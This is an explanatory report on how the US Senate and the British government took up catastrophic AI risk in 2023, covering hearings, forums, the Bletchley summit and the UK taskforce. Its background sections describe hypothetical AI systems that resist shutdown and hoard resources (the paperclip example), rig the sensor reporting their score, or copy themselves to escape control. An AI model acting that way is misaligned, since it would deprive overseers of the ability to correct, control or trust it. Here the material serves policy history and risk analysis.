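# Rapid government uptake of AI catastrophic risk in 2023

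## What is catastrophic AI risk, and who was warning of it before 2023?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a comparable disaster. Until 2023 it was mainly the concern of a few hundred researchers, some staff of AI companies and a handful of donors. Governments took it up soon after OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, US senators had questioned witnesses about human extinction, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded a state body to test AI models, and President Joe Biden had ordered developers to report their largest training runs.

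People who work on catastrophic AI risk still disagree about how to interpret the speed of the government response. Some think officials had been willing to listen for years, but hardly anyone had approached them. Others think ChatGPT made officials willing to listen, and that approaching them earlier would have achieved nothing or done some harm.

### The risk

A disaster of this kind could result from misuse, an accident or a loss of human control over the AI. *Existential risk* is the extreme case: human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. An official can therefore take catastrophic risk seriously without believing that AI poses an existential risk. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the subject, reserves "existential"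 for harms morally comparable to extinction or worse.

The usual example of misuse is a biological weapon. Someone who wants to start an epidemic but lacks the training asks an AI model for help, and the model provides a plan and advice when a step fails, as an experienced virologist could. The AI has done what its user asked, without malfunctioning.

Loss of control is harder to picture, and the best-known illustration, from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is deliberately silly. In Burden's retelling, a system far more intelligent than any human has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could make more by turning the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory, and that people would try to stop it, which gives it a reason to prevent them from doing so. A narrower instruction may not help. If its makers ask for exactly one million paperclips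 and then a shutdown, the system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting with every resource it can get. The system acts without malice. The general claim is that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and resist changes to the goal. Burden points out that this claim assumes the system would pursue its goal as a strict maximiser. Humans are intelligent and do not obviously behave that way, and whether a very capable AI would is an open question.

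Holden Karnofsky described a version of the risk closer to ordinary engineering in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the field's main funder. He started from programs that learn by maximising a score, as some then did on Atari video games. A much more capable program with access to the outside world might find that it could score higher by rigging the sensor that reports the score than by playing well, and it could then avoid being switched off. Testers might see nothing wrong, because the program would need a lot of real-world data to discover how to do this. Karnofsky classed such cases as accidents, while others use the term "loss of control", and the two labels overlap a good deal.

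Karnofsky's overall view was fairly moderate. In the post, he estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, within 20 years. He expected its effects to be good on the whole, and thought the catastrophic risks did not apply to the AI systems that existed then.

### The field before 2023

The worry is much older than the field. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. He said it would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Burden treats nearly everything written before 2000 as this kind of speculation.

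In 2000 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to studying the dangers of AI and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based in Berkeley, California. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, led by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller and drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, so the idea was already in public circulation.

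Very few people inside the AI companies worked on safety. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts the technical safety group at Google DeepMind, probably the second largest anywhere, at three to four full-time researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had only just joined. OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google laboratory, had perhaps one each. Open Philanthropy interviewed 25 other AI researchers around the start of 2016, and Karnofsky reported that most had not spent significant time on the subject.

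The early money came largely from two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Open Philanthropy then overtook them. It had given more than $110 million by March 2019, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*.

Even so, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers worldwide in 2022, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. These figures are rough. The compiler built them up from a list of known organisations, and readers objected that such a list misses people who do the same work in universities under other names. But the field would still have been very small at two or three times that size.

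### Its caution about the public and politicians

The field tried to persuade elite institutions rather than voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a decade in which wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging these institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money paid to train people who took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US federal government. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also from 2026, describes an effort conducted in private among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly.

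Contact with politicians seems to have been limited too. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes an advocate who began meeting US congressional staff in 2023 and asked other people in AI governance for advice. The vast majority had never talked to a congressional staffer. The main exception to the general reticence was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded. Fortune (2023) counted it among the most vocal organisations calling for more regulation.

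Some of what is known about the reasons for this caution comes from its critics. Transformer was looking back on a strategy it considered a failure. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected colleagues' objections to slowing AI down in order to argue against them, and described a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. Grace also warned that this was one person's view of a large community. Karnofsky, by contrast, was describing his own concerns at the time. These and a few other sources give the following reasons.

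- Regulation could come too early, and Karnofsky thought in 2016 that it would probably hold back useful, mostly harmless systems or drive research underground or abroad.
- Publicity could lead to exaggerated press coverage, which Karnofsky believed had already happened to some degree, and the coverage could bring on bad regulation.
- AI researchers who opposed regulation might become hostile to any discussion of risk.
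- People in the AI companies were friends and allies, and they might see a campaign for slower progress as a betrayal.
- Powerful people who learned what advanced AI could do might race to get it first, a danger of the kind that Dewey, in *Potential risks from advanced AI*, a talk from 2017, called "strategic risks".
- A slowdown would fall hardest on the United States and on the most careful companies, so that less careful developers would get there first.
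- Regulators knew too little about advanced AI, which did not yet exist, to regulate it well.
- The attempt looked hopeless, because politicians and voters like the jobs and cures that technology brings, and even AI professors were hard to convince.
- Nobody had settled on a policy ask, meaning a specific measure to request of an official, ideally as draft legal text.
- The field had few people, and time that they spent on outreach was time away from research.
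- Talk of extinction might strike politicians as absurd, a warning that experts also gave to ControlAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, according to *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*.

Several of these are reasons to avoid publicity, and others are reasons to avoid any campaign to slow AI down. Only some of them would have stopped a researcher from quietly briefing a minister.

Just before ChatGPT was released, specialists in AI governance did not know which policies they wanted. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went out in October and November 2022 to 229 people who seemed likely to know the subject. It asked what they thought of funding 53 possible goals, and 107 people replied. Its organisers ran it because they saw "limited strategic clarity" as a key bottleneck.

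### Four levels of uptake

Officials talked about AI often in 2023, but much of what they said concerned jobs, copyright, discrimination or faked videos. Separating four levels of uptake makes it easier to say how far they took up catastrophic risk.

The lowest level is *attention*, which means that officials discuss the issue. A senator who asks a witness whether AI could wipe out humanity is paying attention, whatever the senator thinks of the answer. *Acceptance* means that officials say the risk is real, as governments did at the British summit when they signed a declaration that referred to potentially catastrophic harm. *Priority* means that they commit money, staff or political effort to it, as Britain did when it set up an AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. *Binding action* means that officials impose duties, as Biden did when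 he ordered developers to report their largest training runs.

The grade measures how officials treat catastrophic AI risk, not a law or speech as a whole, so a statute against biased hiring software would not count even though it binds companies. Officials can also skip a level. A ministry might, for example, fund research into a danger that no minister has publicly acknowledged. Voluntary promises by companies do not reach the top level because they impose no legal duty. The promises the White House obtained in July 2023 are still a sign of priority, because it put political effort into getting them.

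### What officials could say and what they would have believed

The *Overton window* is the range of positions that people can voice in politics without seeming absurd. These can differ from the positions people privately hold. *Latent receptiveness* is officials' private readiness to take a warning seriously, which exists before an event reveals it.

Suppose a minister gives an interview in June 2023 expressing worry about AI and extinction. The minister might have been latently receptive, having found the argument plausible in 2019 but kept quiet because no colleague was talking about it and nobody came to ask for anything. Another minister who would have laughed at the argument in 2019 might give the same interview after changing their mind during an evening with ChatGPT. Telling the two apart requires evidence from before ChatGPT's release, or evidence of what happened when somebody did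 ask them for something.

In the spring of 2023, two non-profits published open letters that brought the subject into the news. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

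The second letter was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the preamble to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the sentence was meant to make that easier, which amounts to widening the Overton window.

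The main events, from the release of ChatGPT to the end of 2023, were these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI introduces GPT-4. |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which reaches the news a week later. |
| 29 March 2023 | The British government publishes a white paper, a statement of planned policy, that favours light-touch AI regulation. |
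| 16 May 2023 | A US Senate subcommittee questions Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. |
| 24 May 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement. |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House. |
| 25 July 2023 | The same Senate subcommittee hears Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. |
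| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on AI. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. |

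## How much of the 2023 Senate hearings was about catastrophic risk?

Catastrophic risk took up very little of the first Senate hearing and a good part of the second, but most of the change came from one senator and a different set of witnesses. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held three hearings on AI in 2023, on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The official transcripts show who raised catastrophic risk and what everyone else discussed.

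### The first hearing, 16 May

The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI. Thirteen senators spoke, four of whom were not on the subcommittee.

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He then listed harms he thought were already happening, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud by impersonation. His "biggest nightmare" was that millions of people would lose their jobs.

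Senators repeatedly compared AI to social media. Many thought Congress had left the platforms alone for too long, and several blamed Section 230, a US law that largely shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he did not want to repeat the mistake. Elections also came up often. Hawley asked whether models that can predict survey answers would help campaigns manipulate voters. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet sent voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay the country singer Garth Brooks when a model imitated his songs.

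The law firm Akin Gump (2023) gave a similar account in a memo the same day. The memo's executive summary lists the committee's concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security.

### Altman's worst fear

Early in the questioning, Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own nightmare, and asked what Altman's nightmare was. Altman responded by talking about jobs. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", and that it would automate some jobs away entirely but the jobs that followed would be better. Montgomery and Marcus also talked about jobs, but Marcus then said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never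 told us what his worst fear actually is".

Blumenthal asked Altman whether he cared to respond, which gave him a second chance to explain to the Senate, under oath, how AI might end humanity. Altman again began with jobs. He then said his worst fears were that the field and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought "could happen a lot of different ways". If the technology went wrong, he said, it could "go quite wrong". He did not name any of the ways, and no senator asked him to be more specific. Blumenthal thanked him and gave the floor to Hawley.

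The sentence Blumenthal quoted is hard to read as a remark about employment. He may not have been thinking about extinction in May, or he may have wanted to introduce his question gently. The end of the hearing gives some support to the second explanation, because he mentioned that he had talked to Altman privately and said that the danger from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated.

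John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, was much blunter. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to "kill all of us and hurt us the entire time that we are dying". He then asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control, which was the most concrete statement about catastrophic risk that anyone made that day. Kennedy asked Altman to send the details, then asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules and whether he made a lot of money.

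### The proposal to license powerful models

Altman had already suggested in his opening statement that the government might require licences and tests for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, immediately supported the idea, pointing out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence. Marcus agreed. Montgomery thought some tools might need a licence, but IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

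Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI, and pointed out that Congress could require labels on fake images without one. Altman conceded this, and said licensing was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than for what the models of 2023 could do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task.

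Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked what threshold the law should use. Altman replied that the easiest measure would be a model's *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The threshold would have to change over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing. Altman would have preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as changing people's beliefs or behaviour, or helping to create new biological agents.

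Licensing, the proposal that senators liked best, was partly a policy against catastrophic risk, but most of them wanted it for other reasons. Hirono asked how a licence would protect the country from "harmful content". Peter Welch of Vermont wanted an agency to protect privacy and intellectual property and to deal with bias and disinformation. Support for licensing in May is therefore weak evidence that senators were worried about catastrophe.

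The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause got little support. Hawley pressed all three witnesses on whether the signatories were right. Marcus had signed, but said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally" and wanted to hold back mass deployment rather than research. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he objected to pausing for a fixed period. Cory Booker of New Jersey said nobody was going to pause, and Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries would carry on.

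Near the end of the hearing, Marcus, one of the witnesses, said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman, also a witness, agreed that most of the time had been spent on current risks and thought this appropriate, but he asked the senators to spend time on more capable systems as well. A few minutes later, Hawley read out a list he had been keeping of the harms AI might do and asked whether he had missed anything. The list covered jobs, privacy, the manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and elections.

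### The second hearing, 25 July

By the hearing in late July, the heads of the main AI companies had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and the White House had announced its voluntary commitments four days earlier. The new witnesses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, each described a catastrophic risk in their opening statements, which none of the three witnesses in May had done.

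Blumenthal's opening had changed just as much. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), he said he kept hearing the word "scary" from people in Connecticut and elsewhere. The image of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", perhaps creating viruses that could cause a pandemic, held their attention. He told the witnesses that their written testimony had reinforced these fears, called their views "objective, fact-based", and spoke of "potentially even human extinction". He wanted an agency that would write rules and also fund research into countermeasures, for instance against a system that resists being switched off. He considered the White House commitments a good start but "unspecific and unenforceable".

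Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Some of the steps in making one require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, which he said helps keep people safe. Anthropic had studied the problem for six months with biosecurity experts and found that the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei said there was a substantial risk that in two to three years AI would fill in all the missing pieces, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. Asked at the end what Congress should do first, he called for compulsory testing and said he would aim to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. He based the forecast on his own company's research and gave the senators no figures from it, but he did give a date and a mechanism, and no one had offered either in May.

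Bengio and Russell testified about loss of control. Bengio said that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He worried that a system might develop strategies that conflict with human values without anyone intending it to. Besides licensing, he asked for secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to work on defences against "rogue" AI, because some people would ignore any regulation. He told Blumenthal that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", a figure he called his own calculation and did not explain.

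Russell told the subcommittee that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. He compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens announcing their arrival. He said the core problem was systems that pursue a badly specified goal. Social media algorithms, for example, were meant to maximise clicks and learned to do so by manipulating their users. He said the problem was worse with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, because their developers did not know what goals the models had absorbed. He proposed a compulsory off switch for any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. He also proposed a power to force companies to withdraw systems that break the rules, which would give companies a strong reason to find out how their products work.

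Blumenthal returned to these subjects several times, asking about off switches, a duty to report dangerous incidents, and open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. When he said that all three witnesses seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, Bengio answered that it could take a few years or a couple of decades.

*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post by an observer, said the hearing dealt with existential risk "a surprising amount", but senators other than Blumenthal hardly discussed it. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned, how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the chip supply, and why contractors in Kenya who screened violent material for ChatGPT had earned as little as $1.46 an hour. He said the "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI. Klobuchar asked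 about faked videos of candidates and phone scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice. Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' earnings. Even Blumenthal's first question to the witnesses was about threats to the 2024 election, and his press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, put election security first.

### A count by senator

The table below shows how many senators raised each subject in their remarks or questions, based on the two transcripts. A passing mention counts as much as a long discussion, but jokes and witnesses' answers do not count. The last row covers the witnesses instead and uses a different test.

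| Subject | 16 May (13 senators spoke) | 25 July (4 senators spoke) |
|---|---|---|
| Social media or Section 230 | 9 | 4 |
| Elections or disinformation | 6 | 3 |
| Privacy or personal data | 6 | 3 |
| Copyright, artists or news publishers | 4 | 1 |
| China | 4 | 2 |
| Jobs lost or sent abroad | 2 | 2 |
| Control of AI by a few companies | 2 | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk | 2 | 1 |
| *Witnesses who described a catastrophic risk in their opening statement* | *0 of 3* | *3 of 3* |

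The two senators in the catastrophic-risk row for May are Kennedy and Blumenthal, and Blumenthal is included only because he read out Altman's sentence. Hawley and Graham both compared AI to the atom bomb in May, and Hirono spoke of "major harms" from AGI. The table leaves these three out because none of them described a catastrophe that AI might cause, but a looser rule would raise the May figure from two to five. July had only four speakers, so the proportions don't show much.

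Still, given the count, it is hard to argue that the Senate as a whole became more worried about catastrophe between May and July. Blumenthal did, or at least began to say so in public, and the subcommittee heard from three people who had thought about the subject for years. The other three senators who spoke in July had also spoken in May, and they raised much the same subjects both times. Jobs dominate the exchange about Altman's worst fear, so it is mildly surprising that at each hearing only Blumenthal and Hawley brought them up.

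### The September framework

On 7 September, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law. CSET, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, lists its five parts:

- an independent body that would license AI developers
- legal liability for harms
- national security and international competition
- transparency
- the protection of consumers and children

Blumenthal called the bipartisan framework the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

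The framework's licensing proposal bears most directly on catastrophic risk, because a licensing body could refuse to approve a model if tests showed it could help with biological weapons. But the framework could also work as a fairly ordinary consumer protection law. The summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, gives privacy violations and deepfakes as its examples of harm and does not mention extinction, biological weapons or loss of control (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023).

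The subcommittee's third hearing, five days later, was about turning the outline into legislation. In his opening statement, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Blumenthal recalled asking Altman about his greatest fear and then repeated his own, which was mass unemployment. The statement does not repeat his July warning about extinction.

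Two witnesses from large technology companies disagreed at this hearing about loss of control. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, called uncontrollable AGI "science fiction, not reality". He argued that AI is a computer program limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it can produce, so humans will always decide how much power to give it. This does not really answer Russell, whose concern was that people might hand over power to a system whose goals they had misunderstood. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, also used the phrase "science fiction", but said regulation would be needed to keep loss of control fictional. He supported licences for advanced models, and "safety brakes", similar to household circuit breakers, for any AI that runs critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid.

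### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, did not think committee hearings were enough. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* records his plan for "AI Insight Forums" on ten topics. One was "guarding against doomsday scenarios", and others included copyright and the workforce.

All nine forums took place behind closed doors, so there is no transcript for measuring how much time each subject got. The eighth, on the morning of 6 December, dealt with doomsday scenarios. Its first hour covered long-term risks and its second covered possible solutions, according to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023). The Senate majority leader had put the subject on the official agenda under its own name, which would have been hard to imagine a short time earlier, when the field avoided politicians. But the subject got only one morning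 in a series that lasted all autumn.

The guests disagreed. Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the senators that future general AI systems would differ in kind from earlier technologies, and that "the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years" would not work. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that humans should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, took the opposite side in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), tracing most doomsday scenarios to the idea of a "god-like" AI and calling it misleading to claim that developers were playing God. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) also lists a trade union official and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen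 Horowitz among the participants.

Attendees described a clear divide over the size of the risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped organise the forums, said he wanted a shared vocabulary for different levels of risk and a way to measure them. The request was sensible, but it belongs to an early stage of lawmaking.

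*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) lists points on which Schumer thought everyone at the session could agree. The first is that AI has enormous potential and, if left unchecked, "poses both immediate and long-term risks". The second is that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer under certain conditions. Blumenthal's witnesses had been more wary of open source in July. Bengio quoted Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software, and Amodei warned that a company cannot monitor or withdraw a model once it has released it as open source. Open-source release was one of the few practical questions about catastrophic risk that came up at both the July hearing and Schumer's session, and the Senate heard conflicting advice on it without choosing a side.

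The ninth forum, held the same afternoon, dealt with national security. Its conclusions were more definite and pointed towards faster development. *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) lists points of consensus, including that American leadership in AI was a military advantage and that the defence AI industry needed more public money.

### What the Senate did about it

None of this became law in 2023. AGORA still classed Blumenthal and Hawley's framework as a proposal a year after they published it. Before the July hearing, they had also introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, but it concerned lawsuits rather than catastrophic risk, and it did not pass either. Axios reported that when the forums ended, participants were hoping for "significant legislative groundwork" in 2024.

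Of the four levels of uptake, the Senate clearly reached attention. Acceptance varied by senator. Blumenthal called the danger real and urgent in July, but Schumer's phrase "long-term risks" was too vague to show acceptance, and the Senate as a body took no position. Priority is the hardest level to judge. Three hearings, a framework and nine forums took a lot of political effort, but nearly all of it was for AI in general. Only about one hearing and one morning's forum dealt specifically with catastrophic risk, which seems too little to count as priority for the whole chamber, though it probably does for Blumenthal. The Senate took no binding action. A company that wanted to train a model far more powerful than GPT-4 had no more duties to Congress in December 2023 than in January.

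## How did Britain get from light-touch regulation to a safety summit and institute in seven months?

The British government took up catastrophic AI risk in 2023 without changing its position on regulation. In March it thought it was too early to make rules for the most capable AI models, and in late October Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said much the same. But the government took on new work itself. By 2 November it had founded a permanent body to test AI models for dangers, and China and the United States had both signed a British-led declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm.

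### The white paper and the first taskforce

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, set out plans to leave AI regulation to existing regulators. Each would apply five broad principles, including fairness and transparency, within its own field, so a financial regulator would deal with AI in banks. Ministers did not intend to create a new AI regulator or, at first, to put the principles into law. They wanted rules to depend on how people used AI rather than on the technology itself.

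This approach suits *foundation models* poorly. These are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that other businesses adapt for many uses. A fault in one can spread to every product that relies on it, and no single regulator is responsible for it. Ministers acknowledged the problem and promised to monitor it, but argued that specific action would be "premature" because it might stifle innovation and keep people from adopting AI.

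Still, the white paper briefly addressed catastrophic risk. The government planned a central team to track AI risks across the economy, and listed existential risk from AGI and "AI biosecurity risks" as examples of unlikely but high-impact risks. The white paper also suggested that the law might require developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and asked for views on how to measure compute. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter probably prompted none of this, because it made the news the day the white paper came out. But ChatGPT had been available for four months by then, so these passages are weak evidence of what officials believed before its release.

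The government had also announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March, and on 24 April it gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* is mostly about economic growth. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capability, meaning Britain's own ability to develop and use foundation models, and wide adoption by businesses and public services. The taskforce would invest in infrastructure and in AI for public services, with the first trials expected within six months. Modelled on the Covid vaccine taskforce, it would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

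Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also promised that the taskforce would prioritise safety, arguing that businesses and the public had to trust AI before they would use it. That is a good reason to stop a model from giving wrong medical advice, but a much weaker one for checking whether it could help somebody make a virus.

### The Downing Street meeting

On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to that day's joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The government had previously covered the subject in a box deep inside a white paper, and now raised it in a short public statement in the prime minister's name.

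Two later accounts give more detail but differ on how active a part the company heads played. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak takes the lead, surprising his visitors after a polite conversation about the economy by saying that he wants to talk about the risks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, cites 2024 reporting for the claim that the three men argued for a summit led by Britain.

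| | UK government, same day | TIME, January 2025 | Ritchie and colleagues, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks | Discussed, without saying who raised them | Sunak raised the risks | Discussed, without saying who raised them |
| A summit | Not mentioned | Sunak invited the company heads to one | The company heads argued that Britain could lead one |
| The statement on extinction | Not mentioned | Sunak asked why they had signed it | They signed it, but no mention of Sunak asking about it |
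| Access to models | Not mentioned | Each company head agreed to give it | Not mentioned |

In the third row, two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak asked about the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety did not publish it until 30 May, six days later. Sunak could have heard about the statement early, because its organisers must have collected the signatures before publishing it. TIME's sources, speaking long after the event, may also have confused this meeting with a later conversation. No published evidence supports either explanation, and a mistake about the statement would not make the rest of the account wrong.

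The accounts of who proposed the summit may not conflict, since the company heads could have argued for one and Sunak could have invited them to it in the same hour. Who had the idea first matters mainly because critics later accused the industry of capturing the summit, and their case would be stronger if the industry had suggested it. A House of Lords committee had already proposed in 2018 that Britain host a summit on AI ethics.

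Sunak's government put "existential threats" in writing before the extinction statement came out, so the published statement cannot have been what first moved the government, although it clearly helped afterwards. It is fairly certain that the decision to hold a summit came either before the meeting or within two weeks of it.

### June 2023

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, just before a meeting with President Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cites the experts' warning of the previous week and the meeting in Downing Street. The government also presented the summit as an opportunity for Britain, saying that leaving the EU allowed it to act faster and that the American software company Palantir had chosen Britain for its European AI headquarters. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces*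 (2023) reported that Sunak hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but the summit produced neither.

The government's worry about AI is hard to separate from its ambition for Britain, and Sunak did not try to separate them. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, told technology companies on 12 June that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He said Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government, with £100 million for its taskforce. Ministers had announced the same money seven weeks earlier, in April, but said then that it would go mainly towards infrastructure and public services.

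On 18 June the government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce. Less than three months after calling rules for foundation models premature, it had given its main AI project to someone who had signed the pause letter. Ritchie and colleagues quote Hogarth's warning about the race to build AGI: "We are not powerless to slow down this race". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes safety research as "a key focus" for the taskforce before the summit. To limit conflicts of interest, Hogarth agreed to measures such as selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

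The government later renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the new name narrowed the subject to the few companies that could build such models.

Sunak's speech had offered research, a summit and better public services, but no new rules for companies. Some observers at the time still took the government's change of approach for a turn towards regulation, including the law firm Stephenson Harwood in *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), written on 20 June.

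### What "early or priority access" meant

In the same speech, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share. According to TIME, officials did not know either; they had negotiated the phrase with the companies but not the technical details.

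The biggest open question was whether Britain would receive the models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model, alter it and examine its workings. Having them would have let the government ask a model about nuclear secrets on its own secure computers, instead of sending the questions to a machine owned by the company, which might have been able to read them.

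The government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and handing them to one government would make it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. The companies had also spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from foreign spies and other thieves. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they had in mind through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

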